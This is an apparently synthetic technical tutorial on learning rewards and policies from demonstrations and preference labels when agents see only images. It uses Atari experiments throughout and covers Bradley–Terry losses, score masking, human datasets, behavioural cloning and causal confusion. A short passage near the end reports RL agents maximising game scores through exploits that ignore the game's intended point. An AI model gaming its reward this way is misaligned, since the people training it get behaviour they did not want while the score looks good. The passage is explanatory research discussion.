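# Learning rewards and policies from demonstrations and preferences when observations are images

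## The problem and the basic concepts

Methods for learning from demonstrations and preferences train an agent (a program that acts in some environment) when nobody has written down a numerical measure of success. People supply recordings of someone doing the task, or judge which of two attempts is better, and a learning algorithm uses the recordings or judgments to shape the agent's behaviour. Many such agents receive only images, such as pictures from a robot's camera or the screen of a game.

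In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each broken brick scores points. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent on this game after blacking out the score. They had nine recorded games by an expert game tester, 10,475 steps in all, or under twelve minutes of play. The tester's scores ranged from 17 to 79 and averaged 38, but the agent received only the images, the tester's moves and, later, judgments about pairs of short clips. The emulator still keeps the score, so researchers can check afterwards how well the agent plays. This is the main reason to use Atari to study tasks that have no score.

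### The decision process

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error, describes a task like this as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step. In Breakout, the natural reward is the change in score, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) defined it this way in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has only a few actions to choose from. The original console had a paddle with continuous travel, but the standard research emulator reduces it to discrete left and right moves, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*.

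The agent receives an observation $o_t$ rather than the state itself. For an Atari console, the state is 128 bytes of memory, according to *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), and the observation is the picture on the screen.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action for a given observation; in all the work on images it is a neural network. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and often actions from start to finish, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is its total reward:

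$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Ibarz and colleagues used, a point scored 100 steps from now (nearly seven seconds of play) is worth 0.37 of a point scored now. Published Atari scores leave out the discount, so the true return of a Breakout game is its final score. Agents therefore train on a slightly different quantity from the one researchers report, and Castro wants papers to state this mismatch openly.

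An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which requires $r_t$ at every step. Hiding the score removes $r_t$ but leaves the rest of the decision process unchanged.

### Policies, rewards and the data for learning them

When the reward is missing, a method can learn the policy directly. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning of the demonstrator's action from each observation. A method can also first learn a reward function $\hat r$ and then give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring from demonstrations the reward that the demonstrator is pursuing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as one between learning how an expert solves a task and learning why the expert behaves that way.

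The choice between copying a demonstrator and maximising a reward affects how good the agent can become. A strong Breakout player opens a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears bricks unaided. The tester in the recordings of Ibarz and colleagues never did this, so a faithful copy of the tester will not do it either. An agent that maximises a reward for broken bricks can discover the tunnel by chance and keep using it. However, such an agent has to practise, while pure cloning requires no play. The agents Ibarz and colleagues trained took 50 million steps, equivalent to more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed.

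The types of data also differ in what people must do to provide them. Demonstrations with actions require someone who can do the task and equipment that records both the screen and the person's actions. Video without actions doesn't require recording the actions, but the learner must then work out which actions would produce the events on the screen. Preferences and rankings are judgments in which a person picks the better of two clips or orders whole recordings from worst to best. Judging takes less skill than playing, but it also provides less information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

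Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and uses the discriminator's output as a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned rewards from clip comparisons alone, and Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to this method. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. They also describe an earlier method that rewards the agent for reaching checkpoints taken from an expert's video.

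| Method | Data | Demonstrator's actions needed? | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | Yes | Policy |
| Behavioural cloning from observation | Video | No | Policy |
| GAIL | Demonstrations | Yes | Policy, using a discriminator |
| Checkpoint rewards | Expert video | No | Reward, then policy |
| T-REX | Ranked video | No | Reward, then policy |
| Clip comparisons | Preference labels | No demonstrations | Reward and policy together |
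| Clip comparisons with demonstrations | Preference labels and demonstrations | Yes | Reward and policy together |

### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference label contains no number, so learning a reward from labels requires an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the learned rewards over all the observations in a clip $\sigma$. The model then sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

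$$P = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, and it equals the log-odds of the preference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The sum has no discount, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when good things happen within a clip.

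Training fits $\hat r$ by minimising the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. With $\mu = 1$ if the person chose clip 1, $\mu = 0$ if the person chose clip 2, and $\mu = 0.5$ for a tie, the loss on one pair is

$$L = -\mu \log P - (1-\mu)\log(1-P)$$

Suppose the summed rewards are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then $P = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the person preferred clip 1, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the person preferred clip 2, it is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. For a tie, the loss is 0.813, which training can reduce to a minimum of 0.693 by making the two sums equal.

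The slope of the loss with respect to $\hat R(\sigma_1)$ is $P - \mu$. In the example this is −0.269 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.731 when it does not, so the slope is nearly three times as steep for a surprising label as for an expected one. Each label affects the predicted reward of every observation in the clip, because it does not show which moment decided the preference. The model can learn a reward for breaking bricks only over many pairs, as frames with breaking bricks turn up more often in the preferred clips.

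People also make mistakes when the difference is obvious, but the plain formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. This changes the 0.731 above to 0.708 and keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

### Reward ambiguity

More than one reward usually fits the data. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the game tester's and one that never moves the paddle. No number of recorded games can exclude this reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour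 does not identify the reward. A method that infers rewards from demonstrations alone therefore needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates.

Brown and colleagues point out that a single strict preference rules out the all-zero reward, because the better clip must have the higher sum of rewards and the all-zero reward gives both clips a sum of zero. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes in the labels, so under it a preference counts against the all-zero reward without ruling it out. The all-zero reward gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 for every pair, and a reward that predicts the labels better will have a lower total loss as labels accumulate.

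Preferences between clips of equal length also leave the reward ambiguous, because they cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every observation. Adding $c$ to each reward raises the total for every 25-step clip by $25c$, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The constant does not affect which policy is optimal if all attempts last equally long. If their lengths differ, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can. For example, suppose one way of playing Breakout breaks 5 bricks in 100 steps before the game ends, and another breaks 6 bricks in 300 steps. At one point per brick and without discounting, the second is better by 6 to 5. If 0.01 is subtracted from the reward at every step, the first is better by 4 to 3.

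Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, including clips of unequal length, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The result requires people to err exactly as the model assumes, which is a demanding condition. More practically, they point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies.

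### What images change

Images make the problem harder than it would be for an agent that received the console's memory directly, partly because they are so large. A colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels holds about 100,000 numbers, while the state it represents takes up 128 bytes. Even after the usual reduction to four small greyscale frames, an observation has 28,224 numbers, more than twice the number of steps in the nine Breakout recordings. Most of these numbers describe the background, and only a few describe the ball. With so many inputs and so few examples, a network can easily fit the data using pixels that have nothing to do with the task. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that a slight difference between how the score was blanked out in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames was enough to cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.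 Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent more robust hurt its performance significantly.

A single image can also omit information that a policy needs. A Breakout frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the right paddle move depends on the direction. A policy cloned from single frames would therefore be trained on nearly identical images paired with opposite actions. The usual remedy is to supply the last four frames together. Hausknecht and Stone report that nobody had found a game among the 49 commonly used Atari games for which four frames were too few. They also tested a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Given one frame at a time, it did about as well on average across nine games as a network given four frames.

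Castro is less satisfied with frame stacking. Performance changes considerably with the number of frames that researchers stack or skip, and Castro takes this as a sign that Atari is only partially observed and that stacking is a way of coping with it. Four frames are plainly enough to capture the motion of a ball, so the disagreement matters more for games that require longer memory. It also applies to learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues made the Atari reward a function of the last four observations, so it cannot depend on earlier events that have left no trace on the screen.

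Another problem is shortcuts, which are cues in the image that correlate with the right answer without being the reason for it. The score display is the clearest example. A reward network whose input includes the score could fit the labels by detecting when the score changes, without learning anything about balls or bricks. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score for this reason, and Brown and colleagues masked both the score and the number of lives.

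Cues that nobody thought to mask are a greater worry. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy on two sets of recordings. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out C, because the policy had learned to choose actions based on the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction.

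Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define this kind of shortcut in terms of a task $T$ and a visual cue $Z$ that is irrelevant to it. A shortcut is available when $T$ and $Z$ are statistically dependent in the training data, and a policy has taken it when its actions follow $Z$ instead of $T$. Pairing each task with another task's cue, as in the robot test, exposes the fault, which the original pairings hide because following $T$ and following $Z$ give the same action there. Imitation learning researchers call the underlying fault causal confusion, and *PerturBot* (2026) likewise concludes that a policy can match the expert's actions while relying on the wrong evidence.

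More varied data help, within limits. For two collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues derive a normalised dependence between task and viewpoint of $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and the viewpoints within each collection. With a single task and a single viewpoint per collection, $C = 0$ and the dependence is 1, its maximum. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the dependence falls to one third. Part of that fall comes from the normalising, because the viewpoint still identifies which collection a recording belongs to, and therefore which half of the tasks it could show. Overlap between the collections weakens that link.

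Whether a robot policy follows the camera viewpoint depends on the network as well as the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several policies on the same recordings. Each policy was built on a vision-language model, a pretrained network that relates images to text. Some policies followed the viewpoint and others did not. Neither the size of the vision-language model nor its general benchmark results predicted which ones would.

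## Setting up an Atari experiment with the score hidden

Researchers train Atari agents in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a program built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. At each step, ALE takes a joystick action from the learning algorithm and returns the screen image and the change in score. An experiment with a hidden score passes only the image to the algorithm. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues say that one of the platform's strengths is that outside developers made the games, so researchers could not design them to suit their own methods.

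### Images, actions and starting positions

The console produces 60 frames a second. In the standard set-up, the agent picks an action every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions a second, which simplifies the learning problem and speeds up training.

Some games draw an object only on every other frame, because the slow-fading phosphor of a 1970s television hid the flicker. An agent that saw only every fourth frame might never see the object, since those frames could all be ones where it isn't drawn. The set-up therefore combines two successive frames, keeping the brighter value at each pixel.

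The next step shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels and turns it grey, which leaves 7,056 numbers. This makes the network smaller and faster to train, but some detail is lost. An object two pixels wide becomes about one pixel wide, and objects that differ only in colour can look alike.

Finally, the set-up stacks the last four images so that the network can detect motion. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025), in *Simple, Good, Fast*, removed the stack from an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The agent then failed completely in Boxing and Breakout. In Kung Fu Master its performance dropped only slightly, possibly because the enemies face the way they walk, so a single image shows their direction.

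The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. Ibarz and colleagues give the agent all 18 in every game, as do Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, so one network design fits every game. However, some inputs have no effect in many games, so a cloned policy can choose a different action from the demonstrator's recorded one and still produce the same result on the screen.

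The ALE is deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions, without using the screen images. Demonstrations make this easier, since replaying a demonstrator's actions from the same start reproduces the demonstrator's score. Machado and colleagues built the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this flaw by searching for a good sequence of actions and repeating the best one found so far. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent.

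Their remedy, sticky actions, gives the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With four frames per decision, only about one decision in 256 ($0.25^4$) has no effect at all. An agent that watches the screen therefore keeps nearly full control, while a memorised sequence soon stops matching the game. In Space Invaders, the Brute's average score fell to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same, at 687.

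An older remedy is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, up to 30 in Hester and colleagues' work and up to 90 in Ibarz and colleagues'. This changes only the starting point, and the game is deterministic from then on. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under it, and that in Freeway the wait has no effect. Sticky actions are the better test, but not all researchers use them. Robine and colleagues, for example, used deterministic games and had the agent take a random action 1% of the time.

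### How the score leaks and how to block it

Much of the information in the reward signal also appears on the screen, so discarding the signal does not fully hide the score. Brown and colleagues masked the score display out of concern that a reward network would simply count the digits, since a four-digit score is higher than a three-digit one.

They also masked several other displays. Their training method makes these displays especially informative because it takes the clip from the better game at the same point as the clip from the worse game, or later. Anything that shows how far a game has progressed therefore helps predict which clip is labeled as better. For example, a network could learn from the number of lives that losing lives is bad or, since players have fewer lives late in a game, that having few lives is good.

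In Beam Rider, the experimenters hid the sector number, which shows the level reached, and the number of enemy ships left, which falls as the player destroys them. In Enduro, a racing game, they hid the car's position in the race, because a network could infer the driver's success from it without using the image of the road. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they hid the count of rescued divers, which tracks one part of the task, and the oxygen meter, which drains under water and refills at the surface. In Hero, they hid the power level and the inventory, which both run down as the player works through a level and so indicate how much time has passed.

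The masks did not remove every such cue. In Enduro they covered only the lower half of the dashboard, and Brown and colleagues' attention maps show that the reward network gave some weight to the odometer. Masking also hides useful information. A person judging Seaquest would look at the oxygen meter to see whether the submarine needs to surface, but a reward network without the meter cannot distinguish a full tank from a nearly empty one.

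The end-of-game signal can also leak information about the task, even when the score is hidden in the image. A reinforcement learning algorithm normally receives this signal because no more reward can follow. Since ending the game cuts off future reward, the agent will learn to stay alive if the learned reward is mostly positive and to die quickly if it is mostly negative, even if no person ever indicated that survival matters. Ibarz and colleagues withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of the game, so the agent experienced one continuous game that occasionally jumped back to the start.

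The agent then had to learn from labels that dying is bad. In Seaquest it did not learn this well enough, and it never learned to resurface for air. The labels carried only a small penalty for the end of a game, and the agent could make up for that penalty by staying under water longer and shooting more enemies.

### Sources of demonstrations and labels

The easiest demonstrator to obtain is another agent. Brown and colleagues trained agents on the real score with a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and saved copies at intervals during training. Twelve copies of increasing skill each played one full game. This method lets researchers control how good the demonstrations are. In Seaquest, where PPO improves quickly, they saved copies ten times as often so that they would have some from when the agent was still weak. But an agent's mistakes differ from a person's, and it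 acts on the same processed images as the learner.

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations that Hester and colleagues had recorded from an expert game tester. The recordings cover 42 games, with three to twelve episodes per game and a limit of 20 minutes per episode. Each game has between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play. The tester far outplayed a DQN-type agent in Private Eye and Pitfall but did much worse than it in Breakout and Pong. In the Pong recordings, the tester scored between −12 and 0, so never finished ahead.

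Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, collected games played by members of the public in a web browser. Because the emulator is deterministic, the website stored only the starting state and the player's inputs, and the researchers later replayed them to regenerate the images. Paddle games such as Breakout are missing because the noisy controller made exact replay almost impossible. The browser's images also sat several pixels higher or lower than the ALE's, so the researchers had to shift them. A slight mismatch in score-blanking badly hurt the agents of Ibarz and colleagues, so such corrections matter.

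Human reaction time causes a further mismatch. A player needs about 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond, so a recording pairs each action with an image that appeared after the one that prompted it. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Breakout in which the player moved left 17 frames late. A stack of four images taken four frames apart reaches back only about 12 frames, so the learner's input no longer included the image that prompted the move. In the paper's recordings, the game pauses at every frame until the player presses a key. Four amateur players produced 7.9 million actions, together with eye-tracking data, and scored far more than people usually do at full speed.

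| Source | Games | Size | Breakout scores | Space Invaders scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained agents (Brown and colleagues) | 8 | 12 episodes per game | Average 15, best 32 | Average 333, best 600 |
| Expert game tester (Hester and colleagues) | 42 | 3 to 12 episodes per game | 17 to 79 | None |
| Atari Grand Challenge (Kurin and colleagues) | 5 | 2,367 episodes, 45 hours | None | 5 to 3,355 |
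| Atari-HEAD, 15-minute trials (Zhang and colleagues) | 20 | 117 hours | Average 440, best 554 | Average 3,527, best 5,130 |

Zhang and colleagues advise splitting a recording into training and test sets before shuffling its frames. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so shuffling first would put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

Preference labels can come from people or from a synthetic oracle, a program that compares the hidden score gained in two clips and picks the one with the higher score. Ibarz and colleagues used an oracle for most of their experiments because it let them run many more experiments. Their full schedule of 6,800 labels covers at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's 50 million, so the agent learns about the score only indirectly and from a small sample.

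An oracle makes no mistakes, whereas the human labellers in the same study erred in 5% to 10% of cases. It also distinguishes clips that would look the same to a viewer. In Enduro, for example, two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle then marks one as clearly better. This oracle did not follow the game score exactly, because the researchers added a penalty for the end of a game in every game except Pong.

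### Measuring the result

The basic measure is the raw score, averaged over many episodes. Raw scores do not compare across games, since a perfect game of Pong scores 21 and a good game of Seaquest scores tens of thousands. Researchers therefore often use a human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

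For example, the T-REX agent of Brown and colleagues averaged 1,032.5 points in Space Invaders. Random play scored 156 in the tests of Kurin and colleagues, and a common figure for human play at full speed is 1,652. The normalised score is $(1032.5 - 156)/(1652 - 156) = 0.59$, or 59% of the way from random to human play. It drops to 26% with the human score of 3,527 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the game pausing. The choice of human score matters even more in Breakout, where T-REX averaged 221.3. That is about seven times the human average at full speed (31.8) but only half the average with pausing (439.7).

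The random baseline also depends on the set-up. T-REX's set-up repeats each action over four frames, but Kurin and colleagues did not do this, so the calculation above mixes two protocols. Other papers change the top of the scale. Ibarz and colleagues set 1 to the best result among their own experiments, and Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, sets it to the score of a trained PPO agent. Kim's median of 0.770 across 26 games is therefore relative to that agent and does not directly measure performance against humans.

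Results also vary between training runs, so researchers repeat a run with different seeds, the numbers that initialise a program's random choices, and report the spread. Playing more episodes with one trained agent doesn't measure this spread. In Breakout, the scores of Ibarz and colleagues depended heavily on whether a run happened to discover the tunnel behind the wall. They trained three agents per setting and showed the standard deviation, while Robine and colleagues trained ten per game and tested each on 100 episodes. Brown and colleagues reported the best of three seeds, so the 59% above is probably higher than a typical run would reach.

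### Other tests that use images

Researchers still regularly use Atari. Robine et al. and Kim both used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. But their agents learned from the real rewards, so their results are not evidence about learning with the score hidden.

The DeepMind Control Suite has simulated bodies that walk, balance or reach. Its actions are continuous forces instead of button presses, and its episodes have a fixed length, which removes the leak from the end of the game. V-D4RL supplies image recordings of such tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used it to test reward models trained on preference labels, so it is a current test for the methods discussed here.

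Procgen generates new levels for its games automatically. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others, which shows whether a learned policy or reward works across the game or only on particular screens. Minecraft adds a first-person view that hides most of the world, and tasks with no score, such as building a house. Repeatable experiments are harder in Minecraft because, as Machado and colleagues point out, the delay between agent and game can vary.

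Robot manipulation is the main setting for recent work, including the 2025 and 2026 studies of camera shortcuts by Xing and colleagues and by Gerigk and colleagues. In simulation, a program can check whether the robot has moved the object to the right place, which provides a hidden measure of success much like the Atari score. Real robots add changes in lighting, camera position and wear, but trials are slow and few because someone usually has to reset the scene and judge each attempt.

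### What a game score leaves out

The game score is an objective check only if it measures what people want. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise the score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. Hester and colleagues report that agents in Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that looks very different from human play.

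The people who labelled clips of Montezuma's Revenge for Ibarz and colleagues marked deaths as bad, although the game does not deduct points for them, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. The low scores in these games could mean that the method learned badly or that it learned accurately from labels with a different aim, and the score alone does not show which.

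A synthetic oracle avoids this difficulty by using nearly the same score to produce the labels and to grade the agent. Such an experiment can show that a method recovers a known reward from comparisons, but only experiments with human labellers can address whether people's comparisons express what they want.

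## Cloning actions from images

Behavioural cloning sidesteps the missing score by treating the demonstrator's recorded actions as labels for the images.

### The loss and the network

Let the demonstrations contain $N$ pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, and let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the network. Cloning minimises the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

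$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary image classification, with up to 18 classes in Atari. A pair adds 0.357 to the sum if the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.7, and 2.303 if the probability is 0.1. Training draws small random batches of pairs, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

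Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, used a network typical of Atari work. Three convolutional layers slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and a final layer gives a probability for each action. They trained the network for five or ten passes through the Atari data. During play, the agent chose actions at random according to these probabilities, which worked better than always taking the most likely one.

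The loss was a poor guide to how well the agent played. Scores barely improved after the first 10% to 50% of training, although the loss kept falling. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied simulated robot tasks in which the policies mostly received object positions instead of images. They found that the success rate kept improving even after the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise, the usual sign of overfitting. This makes it hard to decide when to stop training, because choosing by the game score would use information that the experiment is supposed to withhold.

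### Compounding error

One reason for the mismatch is that the loss measures mistakes on the demonstrator's images, but the agent acts on images produced by its own play. If a cloned Breakout player moves slightly late, it will see the ball in positions that never appear in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

The classical bound puts a number on this. Suppose that a game lasts $T$ steps, that each step can cost at most 1, and that the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ on each of the demonstrator's observations. In the worst case the agent never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step $t$ costs $T - t + 1$. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected extra cost of at most

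$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10, and the largest possible cost is 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be $\epsilon T = 0.1$. A hundred steps is less than seven seconds of Atari play. For a five-minute game of 4,500 steps, the bound is 20,250, which is more than the largest possible cost and so does not limit the cost at all.

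Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state example in 2010 in which the quadratic growth occurs. The best-known remedy is DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. The extra loss then grows in proportion to $\mu T$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger helps when mistakes are easy to repair, but it needs an expert who is available during training.

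Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning often does better than the classical bound suggests. They assume a deterministic expert that the network can represent, and a policy that uses the same weights at every step, as neural network policies normally do. Cloning with the logarithmic loss above then has an expected shortfall of the order of $R \log|\Pi| / n$, where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recorded games. The length of the game, $T$, affects this shortfall only through $R$, so if $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, the shortfall does too, instead of growing with $T^2$.

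The idea is to count whole games instead of single steps. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 5% of games, the chance that it matches the expert throughout 100 recorded games is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the data will almost certainly rule it out. The remaining policies depart from the expert in few games, and in each of those games they can lose at most $R$ in reward, however long the game is.

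Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning a trained agent in Beam Rider, and the shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as they lengthened the game. Human demonstrators fit the assumptions less well because they do not always respond to the same screen in the same way. For such experts, the shortfall must grow with $T^2$ in the worst case when rewards build up at every step. A person may also act on memories of things that four stacked frames do not show, and then the network cannot represent the expert.

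The problem is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look well behaved. Robot policies usually counter this with action chunking, in which they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry them all out before observing again. In two of Park and Levine's simulated tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while policies that used chunks of 25 actions worked.

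Chunks seem to help because the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from earlier states, rather than because it makes fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy does about as well if it decides at every step but bases each decision on an old observation. In theory, predicting from earlier states lowers the worst-case growth of an error over $T$ steps from the order of $2^T$ to the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks or delays of $k$ steps. Over 100 steps with $k = 25$, the growth is still large, but it falls from about $10^{30}$ to about 460,000.

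### Human demonstrations on twelve games

The theory does not establish how well a clone of a human player does in practice. Kanervisto and colleagues tested cloning on five Atari games, two scenarios in the shooter Doom and six games released after 2010. The Atari recordings came from the Atari Grand Challenge and Atari-HEAD collections. For Doom, three players recorded between 45 minutes and an hour per scenario, and for each modern game two players recorded 30 minutes each.

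The table gives the average scores and how much of the gap between random and human scores the clone closed. For Atari, the human score is the average of the top 5% of Grand Challenge games, which is a demanding standard.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clone | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 162.9 | 23,464.0 | 9,691.6 | 41% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 4,740.2 | 1,812.1 | 38% |
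| Doom, health gathering | 3.1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 35% |
| Space Invaders | 158.8 | 1,775.9 | 564.9 | 25% |
| BeamNG.drive | 27.8 | 3,525.0 | 477.1 | 13% |
| Doom, deathmatch | 2.5 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 12% |
| Binding of Isaac: Rebirth | 287.6 | 2,045.8 | 463.4 | 10% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173.3 | 12,902.5 | 811.7 | 5% |
| Boson X | 0 | 170.7 | 2.4 | 1% |
| Super Hexagon | 3.3 | 112.5 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Crypt of the NecroDancer | 0 | 440.4 | about 4 | 1% |
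| Downwell | 92.0 | 1,054.8 | 81.2 | −1% |
| Video Pinball | 22,622.4 | 34,880.1 | 21,715.0 | −7% |

No clone got halfway to the human score, and two did worse than random play. The Atari and Doom scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best result over several settings. The agents still learned something about the games. In BeamNG.drive, for example, the clone accelerated and steered in the right direction but often hit the walls.

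Better recordings helped more than additional ones. In Q*bert, a clone of all 1,136 Grand Challenge games scored barely above random play, while a clone of the best 57 passed 20% of the human score. In Space Invaders, a clone of the best two games scored 193, while a clone of all 905, with about 200 times as many frames, scored 190. But using too few games could lower scores. Q*bert scores fell sharply with less than the top 5% of the data, and in Ms. Pac-Man a clone of two games scored 515, against 774 for the full set.

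Demonstrators with equal scores can produce clones that perform differently. All three Doom players reached the maximum score in every health-gathering game they recorded, but the clones averaged from 4 to 11 points depending on whose recordings they learned from. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the three people played.

Kanervisto and colleagues also measured the effect of human reaction time. To correct for it, they moved every action back by $d$ frames and trained on the new pairs. For the Grand Challenge data, a shift of five frames (83 milliseconds) gave the largest gains, in Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders. For Atari-HEAD, where the game waited for the player, the best shift was only two frames. They recommend a shift of about 100 milliseconds, well below the 250 to 300 milliseconds a person needs to respond to a surprise, perhaps because players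 see much of what is coming and plan for it.

### Causal confusion

A clone can also fail by relying on the wrong part of the image. In Doom, for example, firing the plasma gun produces a long-lasting blue flash, so the flash appears in many of the frames where the player is pressing the fire button. A network can learn to predict firing from the flash, even though the flash is an effect of firing. Such a policy would rarely start shooting and would rarely stop once it had started.

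In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine created a standard test for policies that copy the previous action instead of responding to the game. They printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Players tend to hold an action for several steps, so the number predicts the next action well. If a demonstrator repeats the last action 90% of the time, a policy that copies the number will be right on 90% of the recorded images without using the rest of the image. When this policy plays, however, the number shows its own last action, so it keeps repeating whatever it did first.

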